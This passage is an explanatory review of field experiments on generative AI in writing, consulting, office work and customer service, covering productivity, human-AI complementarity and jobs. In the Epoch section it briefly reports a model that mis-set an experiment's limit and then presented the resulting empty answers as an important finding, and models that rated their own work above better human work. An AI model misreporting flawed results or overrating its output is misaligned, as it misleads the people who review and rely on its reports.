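One result in the working paper seems to point the other way. Without ChatGPT, people spent about a quarter of their time brainstorming, half writing a rough draft and a quarter editing. With it, the share of time spent drafting fell by more than half and the share spent editing more than doubled. This seems to fit the common hopeful view that a machine does the tedious work and the person moves up to judging and polishing.

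Editing took up a larger share of the task mainly because the task got shorter. Editing time rose only from a little under 7 minutes (a quarter of 27) to 8.5 minutes (half of 17), while drafting time fell from over 13 minutes to about 4. Participants also reported these shares themselves, whereas Noy and Zhang's minute-by-minute snapshots of the text show only about three minutes of activity after pasting. Some participants may have counted reading ChatGPT's answer as editing. Either way, the extra attention didn't raise their grades, so the shift towards editing is poor evidence that people and AI complement each other.

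In the working paper, Noy and Zhang also tested a narrower kind of complementarity, in which ChatGPT is most valuable to people with good ideas and weak prose. They compared participants whose writing was poor relative to their other skills with participants whose writing was relatively strong. The two groups gained about equally and would have paid about the same for the tool, roughly half a per cent of their salary.

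The editing result is uncertain, partly because editing time was not randomly assigned. People who got a weak answer from ChatGPT may have edited for longer just to bring it up to the average, which would hide a real benefit of editing. Hardly anyone edited seriously, so the data are also not enough to tell what serious editing would have achieved.

The pay scheme gave participants little reason to try. They earned about $17 an hour on average, so ten minutes of their time was worth nearly three dollars, while raising their grade by one point usually earned them one dollar. A three-dollar bonus for a top grade made editing more worthwhile, but participants who could earn it behaved the same way as the others. Participants seemed to think ChatGPT wrote better than they did. When Noy and Zhang offered some of them the chance to use ChatGPT on their first essay, 19 per cent replaced the essay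 outright and another 17 per cent used ChatGPT to edit it.

### What the tasks left out

The tasks did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company or customer. Each could be described in a short prompt, and a mistake cost the writer a few dollars at most. Noy and Zhang had practical reasons for this design. Anonymous participants have no common employer, so they share no inside knowledge. Simple fact-finding tasks would have felt artificial, and checking every claim in an open-ended research task would have used up the grading budget.

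But people expect AI to complement workers when the work involves context, supervision and responsibility for errors, and the experiment removed all three. It therefore can't refute the complement-first claim about work that has them. It does show that writers could add little to the AI's output without them, even with a model that is now several generations old. Writing generic marketing copy comes close to the experiment's conditions, while a lawyer's court filing, where an invented citation can bring a penalty, is at the other extreme.

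Two weeks after Noy and Zhang's experiment, 34 per cent of the ChatGPT group said they had used the tool in their real jobs in the previous week, compared with 18 per cent of the control group. After two months the figures were 42 and 27 per cent. Users rated it less useful at work than in the experiment (3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.4), probably because real tasks are longer and more complicated.

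Some people who weren't using ChatGPT said that their writing was "unique [and] specific to [their] company products" or depended on current information about their customers. The working paper reports this lack of context as the main reason for not using ChatGPT, but the published article, which includes more responses, gives it less weight. About a third of non-users said the tool wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked context. Another third didn't know about it or had no account, and for the rest it was forbidden at work or usually unavailable. Lack of context was therefore an obstacle in early 2023, but most non-users had some other reason.

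In the published article, Noy and Zhang speculate that ChatGPT would save less time in the wider economy than in their experiment and would complement workers more. Noy told MIT News that people in real jobs have to check facts and write the prompts. The speculation is reasonable and agrees with the complement-first reading, but their experiment provides no evidence for it. They also mention ways to give the model the context it lacks, such as supplying a list of relevant facts or building a customised version for each organisation.

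They are also unsure how many people the remaining work needs. An advertising firm might have one senior manager direct ChatGPT, or ten juniors write prompts and edit the output. They doubt that demand for advertising can grow as much as demand for software when the price falls. In Bessen's terms, that means less elastic demand and fewer marketers. A client who can get acceptable copy from a chatbot may also never commission a freelance writer.

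### Consultants and a misleading spreadsheet

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested what happens when the AI's answer can be wrong. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing good prompts. Everyone first did a similar task without help so the researchers could measure their initial skill.

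About half of the consultants worked through 18 linked tasks on launching a new shoe. They thought up products for a neglected group of customers, chose one, divided the market into segments and wrote the publicity. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more tasks and finished them 25 per cent faster. Graders rated their work more than 40 per cent higher than the control group's. As in Noy and Zhang's experiment, the weaker performers gained most. Those who scored in the lower half on the first task improved their own scores by 43 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for those in the upper half.

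The other consultants were given a business problem with a right answer. They had to advise a company on its brands, using a spreadsheet of sales figures and notes from interviews with its managers. The spreadsheet alone led to the wrong recommendation, and the consultants had to read the interviews closely to see why. Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the problem because people could solve it and GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84 per cent of consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with about 70 per cent of those with GPT-4 and about 60 per cent of those who also had the introduction to prompting. Graders still rated the recommendations written with AI as better, including the wrong ones.

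Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the term "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary between what the AI does well and what it does badly. Tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it, so consultants could not easily tell when to distrust GPT-4. Some kept certain steps for themselves and gave others to GPT-4, while others combined their own work with GPT-4's from sentence to sentence.

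The researchers looked for a problem that GPT-4 would fail, so the 19-point average loss is an estimate of the damage when the AI is wrong, not of how often it is wrong. Later models would probably read the interviews better. The more lasting lesson is that workers complement the machine only if they keep using their advantage over it while it is offering answers. The consultants had the contextual judgement the problem required, as the 84 per cent shows, but many of them stopped using it once a fluent answer was on the screen. A firm that wants careful review has to allow for this when it decides how much to trust its reviewers.

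### Why a person and an AI can do worse than the AI alone

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for the same pattern by pooling 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual results spread around their average). But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Most studies of AI at work have no AI-only group, so they can make only the first comparison.

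The average combines two opposite results. When people alone did better than the AI, the pair did better than either, but when the AI alone did better than people, the pair did worse than the AI alone. In one experiment, which involved classifying photographs of birds, people got 81 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. In another, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent.

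Some simple algebra explains the hotel result. Let h be the person's accuracy, a the AI's, and suppose the question has only two answers, genuine or fake. When the two agree, the answer is settled. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the person has to choose. If the person follows the AI in a share r of the disagreements, without any sense of which ones, the pair's accuracy is

h + r(a − h).

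For any r between 0 and 1, this lies between the person's accuracy and the AI's, so the pair can't beat the better partner and only matches that partner if the person always defers to it. In the hotel experiment, h = 0.55 and a = 0.73, so an accuracy of 0.69 is what we would expect if someone followed the AI in about 78 per cent of disagreements, chosen at random.

When there are two possible answers, a person who overrules the AI raises accuracy on average only if they are right in more than half of those cases. Suppose that the person and the AI make their mistakes independently. Then in the hotel case the person is right and the AI wrong about 15 per cent of the time, and the reverse happens about 33 per cent of the time. A random override would therefore be correct in about 31 per cent of cases and would lower accuracy on average. If the person were right in 60 per cent of the same number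 of overrides, the pair would reach about 75 per cent and beat the AI.

The test gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI in this example were right 95 per cent of the time and the person still 55 per cent, a random override would be right only 6 per cent of the time. To stay useful, the person would need a reliable sign that the AI was wrong in a particular case, such as knowing something about the customer that the AI had not been told. On this arithmetic, a person's general ability to do the task adds less to the result with each better model, while knowledge of the case can stay useful for as long as the AI lacks it.

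Vaccaro and colleagues also found that when people had to choose among answers, the human-AI pair did clearly worse than the better partner alone. When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, the estimate slightly favored the pair but was not statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

They suggest that creative work usually contains some routine production that an AI can take over while the person supplies the ideas. When the task is a decision, the AI and the person often both do the whole job, and someone then has to choose between their answers. A writer can also reuse a good paragraph from a weak draft, whereas a wrong decision, such as a misdiagnosis, leaves nothing to build on.

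There is little evidence on creating content, since only about a tenth of the comparisons involved it and most of the experiments came before tools like ChatGPT were widely used. Noy and Zhang's writers were also creating content, and their work was no better than the AI's raw output. Creative tasks seem to give people a chance to contribute, though they may not take it.

### Copilot in ordinary office work

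All of these studies gave people a defined task and collected what they produced. An office worker's week contains few such tasks and a great deal of email and meetings. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied that kind of week in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*. They tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's programs for email, documents and meetings. Several of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

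The six-month trial covered thousands of workers in many industries and gave Copilot to a randomly chosen group of them. The first version of the paper covered about 6,000 people. Those who used Copilot spent about three fewer hours on email each week, a reduction of a quarter. The average saving among everyone offered it, including people who never opened it, was 1.4 hours. Users also seemed to finish documents somewhat faster, but their time in meetings did not change significantly.

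In a later version, with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, those who used the tool in the second half of the trial spent an estimated two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. Dillon and colleagues detected no change in the number or mix of tasks people did.

The pattern fits the researchers' own explanation. A worker can decide alone to let Copilot summarise a long email thread, but shortening a meeting or handing part of a job to a colleague requires other people to agree. A trial that gives the tool to scattered individuals therefore measures the changes workers can make alone and mostly misses those that need agreement. A firm that gave it to everyone and reorganised the work might see more change.

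The trial's evidence on whether AI complements or substitutes for workers mostly concerns the first of the three questions, whether the tool replaces effort within a task. Copilot replaced two hours of email work a week, about 5 per cent of a 40-hour week. The data came from records of activity in Microsoft's programs, which don't show how good a document was or whether the email still needed a person. There is also no sign that workers used the time to take on more work. Some of the saved time shortened their evening work, which improves the job but doesn't change how much the worker is needed.

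The tools in this trial date from 2023 and 2024 and could do much less without supervision than those on sale now. They helped with individual emails and documents. Researchers have only recently begun to measure, by the standards of a real workplace, whether an AI agent could take over a whole assignment.

### Current models on one research group's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tried to automate its own staff. In an early attempt by one of its researchers, Anson Ho, the AI failed every task, though he expected that to change before the end of the decade. In October 2026 the group published a larger test, outlined by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each got 11 tasks from the group's real work, which involved designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, investigating AI data centres and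 planning research. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

Epoch judged the results against a list of requirements like those it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100 per cent means that Epoch would be fine handing the task over. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

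The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 made a chart too crowded to read even after it was given many samples of Epoch's graphic style, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Astra made its worst mistake when it ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing, and it then reported the empty answers as an important finding about what those models could do.

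This is another example of the jagged frontier, three years later. A reviewer who trusted the write-up would have passed along a false result, and spotting the error required knowing how such experiments go wrong. Noy and Zhang's participants complained in 2023 that ChatGPT didn't know their company. Epoch's models had as much context as a new employee and still misjudged what mattered, so providing the missing background is not enough to ensure good judgement.

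Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports, in results from November 2026, that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two are roughly level at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Benchmarks are standard tests with answers that are easy to mark, and here they did not predict a large difference in the quality of real work.

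The finding that no model met the standard on any task should be read with caution because Epoch removes tasks that AI has learned to do. It dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that excludes tasks already automated will always show people ahead on the rest. Hong and colleagues expect AI to take over more tasks in the same way, each one when the AI's output no longer needs correcting.

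The standard also depends on whom the AI would replace. In the November test, two of the Claude models analysed a data centre as well as an outside contractor, but not as well as an employee. An organisation that buys such analysis could therefore stop using contractors well before it could do without its own staff.

A model that scores 82 per cent may save less than 82 per cent of the labour, because somebody has to find the missing part. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have passed the easier requirements and failed the harder ones. If checking the work takes nearly as long as doing it, AI replaces little of the employee's work. But the models had one attempt and no feedback, and an employee who could send back a draft with comments would probably get better results from them. Epoch tested AI alone against a human standard, with no group of employees working with the same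 models, so its test does not show how much the two could achieve together.

Epoch's 11 tasks are a small sample, and they all come from one small organisation whose staff write about AI for a living. But unlike the 2023 writing tasks, they involved a particular organisation's standards and facts that the AI could get wrong. Noy and Zhang also used an easier test, asking whether the AI's text was as good as what a professional wrote in 27 minutes for a bonus, while Epoch asked whether it would accept the work from its own staff.

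Hong also found that when the models compared their own output with better work by people, they preferred their own. This makes them poor substitutes for human reviewers, even though a firm might hope to end human review sooner by having a second AI check the work.

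## Experiments with AI that suggests replies to customer service staff

Some of the largest trials of AI assistants in real jobs have been in customer service, partly because chat software records how long each conversation took and whether the customer came back. The assistants suggest replies during a chat, and a person is still responsible for every message.

### How a tool passes on the habits of strong staff

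*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) gives the full analysis of the support centre that Brynjolfsson and Li described. It covers 3 million chats by 5,172 people, 1,636 of whom received the assistant. The centre belongs to a large company that sells business software to small American firms, and most of its staff work in the Philippines. A chat lasts about 40 minutes on average, much of it spent working out what is wrong.

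The assistant ran on a version of GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. Its developer trained the model further on past conversations between staff and customers, with labels showing whether the worker had solved the problem, how quickly, and whether the company considered them a top performer. The model learned to favour the top performers' way of handling customers. Another round of training favoured replies that showed empathy and gave the right technical documents. During live chats, the assistant suggested the kind of reply that had tended to solve problems quickly, or a link to the company's documentation. It suggested nothing if it had too few examples of a situation.

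Nobody had to write down what the best staff did differently, much of which is hard to describe. For example, they often ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong problem. A recruit with the assistant can see a suitable question on the screen while the customer waits.

The share of a typical team with the tool rose from about 5 per cent in October 2020 to about 70 per cent in January 2021. Everyone needed a training session first, and only two trainers ran the sessions, so colleagues in the same team started at different times. Those with the tool resolved 0.30 more issues an hour than those still waiting for it, a gain of 15 per cent on their earlier rate of 1.97. Chats got 3.7 minutes shorter, and staff handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

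Managers chose when each person got the tool and may have favoured people who were already improving, but two checks suggest that this did not cause the gain. A small randomised pilot gave 22 people the tool in August 2020, and they improved by a similar amount, although the researchers could compare them only with other colleagues because the data did not identify the pilot's control group. The estimate also grew when the researchers replaced each person's start date with the date their team got its first user.

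The weakest fifth of staff again gained the most, at 36 per cent. New staff who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a rate that colleagues without it took eight to ten months to reach. The two groups were made up of different people, so the assistant may have sped up learning less than this comparison suggests.

Two further findings fit the explanation that the assistant spreads the practices of strong staff. Staff followed 38 per cent of its suggestions on average, and the fifth who followed the most in their first month gained close to 25 per cent in productivity, against 10 per cent for the fifth who followed the fewest. Weaker staff also changed their writing more than strong staff did. On a scale where 1 means that two texts mean the same, the chats of strong and weak staff scored 0.55 without the tool and 0.61 with it. The rise is larger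 than it seems, because a strong worker's own chats from before and after the rollout scored only 0.67. But staff chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and customers may have raised different topics over time, so neither finding proves the explanation.

### What staff could do when the software failed

The AI assistant failed several times, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues test whether staff had only copied its suggestions. If they had, their gains should have disappeared during the outages. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing its capacity, and almost no chats received suggestions. The researchers compared the length of chats during such outages with the same people's chats before they had the tool.

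Staff who had used the assistant for a month were hardly faster during outages, when it gave no suggestions, than they had been before they got it. After three months, they were faster. The improvement appeared among those who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Those who usually didn't follow them were no faster during outages, even after long access. Outages were rare, and the time savings during them looked larger than on normal days, which suggests that the chats were of a different kind. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but it grew with experience, as we would expect if staff were learning.

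Learning matters to whether AI assists or replaces workers because workers can use the skills they learn at their next employer. If a skill exists only in the software, they lose it when they leave.

The assistant also saved the most time on moderately rare problems. Half of all chats concerned payroll and taxes or access to accounts, and the tool shortened these by about 10 per cent. It shortened chats by 14 per cent on topics in the rarest quarter of chats but not the rarest tenth, and by 11 per cent on the rarest tenth. Even new workers know how to handle common problems such as password resets, so suggestions add little. On the rarest problems, the model had few examples to learn from. On moderately rare ones, it had enough examples to be useful, while the individual worker had little experience. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues held a topic's overall frequency constant, the tool shortened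 chats by 15 per cent on the topics a worker had met least often and by 10 per cent on those they had met most.

So the assistant helped staff most when its suggestions went beyond what they already knew. Its suggestions were probably best on common problems, where it had the most examples, but staff gained less from it there than on moderately rare problems. Common problems are also the ones a company would try to automate first, and a company that measured only how much the assistant helped its staff would miss that the assistant might be most reliable there.

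### New staff at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial with a stronger design and much smaller savings. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, randomly gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 customer service workers from 23 January to 19 February 2024. All had been in the job for less than a year. The data cover 2.56 million chats from the trial and the four weeks before it.

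These workers handled refunds, exchanges and similar problems on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Customers first dealt with a chatbot and could move on to a worker if it did not satisfy them. Workers typically had two or three chats open at once, and each chat lasted just under eight minutes. The assistant, which used Alibaba's Qwen language models, suggested a diagnosis and a solution near the start of the chat.

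Access to the tool cut the time taken to identify the problem by 7.9 per cent (about 3 seconds out of 36) and the length of the whole chat by 1.1 per cent (about 5 seconds out of 466). Even a tool that identified the problem instantly would have shortened the average chat by less than 8 per cent, because the rest of the time goes on tasks such as consulting the seller or getting approval for a refund. At the software company, diagnosis took up much of a 40-minute chat, so the same kind of help saved far more time.

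Access to the tool also raised the average customer rating by 0.04 points, from 3.46 on a five-point scale. It increased the share of chats in which staff used a suggestion by 0.228. Dividing the rating increase by this figure gives a gain of about 0.18 points for a worker who goes from never using the suggestions to using them in every chat. By the same method, use cut identification time by 27.6 per cent and chat length by 4.1 per cent. The effects of use are much larger than those of access because 18 per cent of the workers with the tool never used it, and most of the others used it in only some chats.

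Customers came back with the same problem within three days after 38 per cent of chats, and neither having access to the assistant nor using it changed that rate. Ni and colleagues attribute this to Taobao's rules, which fix what staff may offer and did not change during the trial. The assistant helped staff give customers the same answer a little sooner and in better words. Customers also put in less effort, sending fewer pictures and shorter messages, and more of their replies just said "yes" or "thank you".

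The effects of access varied widely between workers. Ni and colleagues sorted staff into five groups by their ratings before the trial and found the following results.

| Rating before the trial | Time to identify the problem | Length of chat | Customer rating | Repeat contacts within three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | −5.7% | +0.81 | no clear change |
| Second fifth | −10.4% | no clear change | +0.19 | no clear change |
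| Middle fifth | −10.9% | −2.3% | +0.08 | no clear change |
| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Highest fifth | −3.9% | no clear change | −0.28 | +0.9 percentage points |

The contrast in ratings may be exaggerated because four weeks of ratings partly reflect luck. Groups picked for low or high scores usually move back towards the average afterwards, with or without a new tool. The estimated gain for the lowest fifth is almost equal to the whole rise in that group's average, from 2.18 to 2.98, so the estimate attributes almost none of the rise to this effect. Even during the trial, the best group's average rating of 3.85 was much higher than the weakest group's.

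Records of how staff moved between chats are another sign that the tool caused trouble for the best workers. When they used it, they spent about 27 per cent more time away from a given chat, though this estimate is imprecise. They took 17 per cent longer to answer while carrying out the solution and 19 per cent longer while closing the chat, stages in which the assistant no longer helped directly. More of their customers came back within ten minutes. Half of their switches led to the opening of another chat, where the assistant does help. Plausibly, the tool made it easy to start the next conversation while the previous customer waited.

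Ni and colleagues checked several other explanations. The best workers did not get noticeably harder problems or worse suggestions, and they had no more chats open than comparable workers without the tool. They used the suggestions in 18 per cent of chats, against 39 per cent for the weakest group, so they are unlikely to have relied on them too much. They also did not take longer to decide whether to accept a suggestion. But the researchers describe their evidence as consistent with a disrupted workflow, not as proof of it.

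The "best" workers here were the best of a group with about four months' experience, so the trial provides little evidence about veterans. At the software company, people with more than a year in the job also solved a slightly smaller share of problems with the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect a different cause there. They think ready-made suggestions may have distracted skilled staff or tempted them to skip working out better replies of their own.

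Staff in all groups did little to separate good suggestions from bad ones. Ni and colleagues checked whether the type of problem in a suggestion matched the type the worker recorded at the end of the chat. The weakest group used 40 per cent of the suggestions that matched and 37 per cent of those that did not, and the best group used 20 and 16 per cent. Some mismatches were harmless, because vague suggestions often counted as mismatches. Still, someone who accepts both kinds at nearly the same rate is close to the person in the hotel-review example who follows the AI at random, and is weak protection against a wrong answer.

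This doesn't show that the AI would have done as well alone, because neither trial included chats that it answered without a person. Alibaba has also tried an AI agent that handles some chats itself, which is the subject of the Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*.

### Complaints that a better reply could not fix

Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard Business School studied a US meal delivery company that gave its chat staff an AI assistant in random order between January and September 2021. The data cover 138 workers and more than 250,000 conversations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary, *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, staff with the tool replied 22 per cent faster, their messages scored higher for empathy, information and solutions, and customers ended their chats in a better mood. The study's model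 predicts that a brand-new worker would reply 70 per cent faster with the tool. Having the tool was equivalent to nearly five months of experience.

The gains depended on what the customer wanted. When customers wrote to cancel a subscription, the assistant helped staff find out why and offer an alternative. When customers repeated an earlier complaint, staff replied faster but customers felt hardly any better. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* attributes the difference to what the replies contained. In cancellation chats, staff with the assistant offered more solutions, such as a low-fat meal plan for a customer who was leaving because of a diet. In repeat complaints, they gave more information but no more solutions. For one customer who kept receiving the wrong deliveries, the assistant could identify the cause, a newly opened fulfilment centre, but the company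 offered credits, which the customer said were "not a solution".

As on Taobao, the limit lay outside the conversation. Someone had to fix the warehouse, however well the replies were worded. In the layered model, the chat was the fast stage and the operation behind it was the bottleneck.

The assistant also did badly after a chatbot had failed. Customers who got an instant reply after struggling with the bot suspected they were still talking to a machine. Slower replies helped rebuild their trust. Staff seem to have sensed some of this, because they used slightly fewer suggestions after the chatbot had misunderstood a customer. The failure may also have made staff trust the assistant less.

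The trial compared people who had the assistant with people who did not, and it never had the AI handle comparable conversations alone. It therefore doesn't test the claim that people with AI do better than automation alone, which the Harvard Business School AI Institute draws from the trial in advising managers to resist replacing staff. The missing comparison matters because Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI usually beat people alone, even where the AI alone does better still.

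In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas also asked the company's workers every day how they felt. Those who worked only in chat were happier once they had the tool. Those who also answered phone calls or emails became less happy when working without it. Very good days became rarer, which Zhang and Narayandas attribute to workers losing the satisfaction of solving customers' problems themselves.

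### Fewer experts or fewer trainees

In all three companies, the newest or weakest workers gained most. But *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* finds that field trials differ on who benefits, and suggests that weaker workers gain when the AI works alongside them during the conversation. A company's best staff also have little to learn from a tool that imitates them. All three assistants date from 2020 to 2023. A current model draws on far more than one company's chats, so more of the staff might learn something from it, and fewer might be able to improve on what it writes.

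AI that suggests replies complements new agents and substitutes for experience, because with it an agent two months into the job can resolve the 2.5 issues an hour that a manager needs. The effect on jobs then depends on whether the employer decides it can do without its new agents or its experienced ones.

Companies might employ fewer experienced staff. If recruits become productive in a quarter of the time, a company loses less when an experienced person leaves and has less reason to pay that person to stay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that each departure costs $10,000 to $20,000, which faster training would reduce. Companies would still need some people who can solve the rarest problems, because the assistant often has no suggestions for those.

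The tool could also lead centres to hire fewer trainees, even though it helps trainees most. The same industry estimates suggest that about 60 per cent of contact centre staff leave every year, so a centre with 100 staff hires about 60 people a year. If 88 people can now do the work, the centre can shrink within a year by filling only 48 of those vacancies, without dismissing anyone. New staff also seem to stay longer when they have the assistant. Departures fell by about 40 per cent among those with less than six months' experience, though the company may have given the tool to people it expected to keep. If turnover in the smaller centre dropped from 60 to 45 per cent, it would hire about 40 people a year, a third fewer than before.

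Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not observe hiring or wages, so their study cannot show which of these happened, or whether extra customer demand made up for the lost jobs.

The best staff supplied many of the examples the model learned from, but they became no faster themselves, and nobody seems to have paid them for the knowledge the tool spreads. Bonuses for measures such as chats per hour made up an estimated 20 to 40 per cent of take-home pay, so the tool probably raised novices' pay more than experts'. Novices' gain may not last, because managers said that companies often raise the targets when too many people reach them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a support worker now produces examples for the model as well as solved problems, and that pay may need to reward both.

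Companies have a practical reason to keep their best staff working out their own answers, since later versions of the model learn from them. Over the months after they got the tool, the best staff followed its suggestions more and more, even though the quality of their chats slipped slightly. If they stop working out their own answers, the next version will have fewer good examples to learn from. The study found no sign yet that newer versions were less useful. People who started later, with a more recent version, gained as much in their first month as people who had started earlier. But the study covers a short period and a fairly stable product, and a major change to the software would bring questions that past chats don't answer.

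One manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that some contact centres already ask their most skilled staff to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. This is a new task in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense, and it requires expertise. But each improved suggestion can reach everyone who uses the tool, so a centre may need only a few people to do this work.

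## Experiments with AI that deals with people directly

In the trials above, a person sent every reply. In August 2024, six months after its trial of the assistant for new staff, Alibaba tested an AI agent that answered Taobao customers directly, in conversations the company judged it able to handle.

### An AI agent with a supervisor

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 680,676 chats by 647 Taobao support workers. The workers were freelancers who answered customers remotely and had been in the job for about a year on average. Alibaba chose 302 of them at random to work with an AI agent from 15 to 31 August, while the other 345 answered every chat themselves. The data also cover the two weeks beforehand, when nobody had the agent.

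Software sorted the incoming chats, making those about standard problems eligible for the AI agent and sending the rest to people. Payments accounted for more than half of the agent's chats but only about 7 per cent of all chats, while after-sales problems accounted for about an eighth of the agent's chats and nearly half of all chats. The agent looked at the customer's orders and earlier chats to work out what was wrong, asked questions, and then followed the decision trees that Alibaba gives its staff.

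A supervisor remained responsible for finishing each chat the agent took. Supervisors could watch the agent's chats on a separate screen while they answered their own customers. Two programs monitored each conversation, one checking for signs of frustration and the other for requests the agent could not deal with. Either program could trigger an escalation (a handover to a person), and supervisors could step in at any time.

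Alibaba pays these workers by the chat, and multiplies the rate by a quality bonus when a person handles the whole chat. For eligible chats, it paid by volume whether the AI agent or the worker did the work, apparently without the bonus. Workers therefore lost nothing when the agent finished a chat alone, so they had little reason to resist it. They also gained little by fixing a chat that had gone wrong.

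Eligible chats made up 5.8 per cent of the total. Wang and colleagues report that the agent shortened them by 16.8 per cent, or about 15.5 per cent when their logarithmic estimate is converted to an ordinary percentage. Customers rated these chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days did not clearly change when the researchers compared workers day by day, but it rose by 2.5 percentage points when they compared workers hour by hour. The agent may therefore have solved slightly fewer problems than staff did.

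The chats left to people became 1.8 per cent shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. Workers with the agent had as many chats open as their colleagues, but some of those chats needed only occasional attention. These workers switched away from their own customers less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one. Here the AI complemented its supervisors, because it took routine work off them and they did the rest slightly better. The gain was small, as one would expect given how few chats the agent took. Across all chats, length fell by about 3 per cent and ratings did not clearly change.

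Alibaba did not send these workers extra chats, so they gave customers the attention they saved. It extended the AI agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended.

### When a person had to take over

Wang and colleagues also studied 11,069 chats that the agent took. They compared each with a similar chat that a worker without the agent had handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Customer rating | Repeat contacts within seven days |
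|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | no clear change |
| Software found the request was beyond the agent | 44% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| The supervisor chose to step in | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 percentage points (weak evidence) |
| Software detected an unhappy customer | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6 percentage points |

The lengths in the table are ordinary percentages, converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates. The conversion matters most for the chats the agent finished alone, which the paper lists as 64.6 per cent shorter but which actually took about half as long.

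The agent finished about a third of its chats alone, or roughly 2 per cent of all chats. In the others, the worker who took over exchanged more than five rounds of messages with the customer. Workers therefore handled an average of about 3.5 rounds for each chat the agent took, compared with about 7 in a typical Taobao chat. The agent saved at most about half the human work, and probably less, because standard problems are likely to need fewer rounds and somebody also had to watch the screen.

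When the agent finished alone, customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, but they rated the experience much lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to how the agent communicated, since it resolved problems about as often as people did. So the human improved the result only if Alibaba cares about ratings as well as closing cases. A company that sees support purely as a cost might accept the lower ratings to save labour.

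Chats that the AI agent handed to a worker for technical reasons matched the quality of ordinary human chats but took a fifth longer. The customer had already spent time with an agent that could not help, and the worker had to start from there. Demirer, Horton and colleagues' model of AI chains also includes the time lost to failed attempts.

Chats went badly when a worker took over after the customer had become unhappy. These workers sent 8.9 messages on average, against about 10 in the other handovers. They also offered fewer solutions and took less initiative, though they expressed as much sympathy. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw these customers as lost and stopped trying. Pay may have contributed, since someone paid by the chat earns nothing extra for time spent calming a customer down. But the differences in effort were modest and can explain only part of a drop of nearly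 a full rating point.

Timing probably explains more. Technical handovers and those that supervisors chose usually came early, when customers were only mildly annoyed. Handovers triggered by frustration tended to come late, because customers have to show frustration before software can detect it. The worker was then left with an unsolved problem and a customer who had run out of patience. When supervisors stepped in early, ratings did not fully recover, but the damage was smaller. Spotting that a conversation is about to go wrong is a useful human skill, but it takes attention, and Taobao's workers had about three chats open at a time.

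Companies could employ people who only supervise the AI. Wang and colleagues expect such people to step in sooner, but also to lose touch with ordinary customer problems and to wear out from dealing with one frustrated customer after another. Workers who also answer their own customers keep their skills, and they produced the small improvement in the chats left to people, but they are more likely to notice trouble late.

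These explanations rest on weaker evidence than the main results. Alibaba assigned the agent to workers at random, so the estimates for all chats, for eligible chats and for the chats left to people come from a randomised comparison. For the breakdown in the table, Wang and colleagues had to match similar chats instead, because nobody can know which chats handled by workers without the agent would have led to a handover. They matched on how upset and urgent the customer's first message was, the type of problem, and the records of the customer and the worker.

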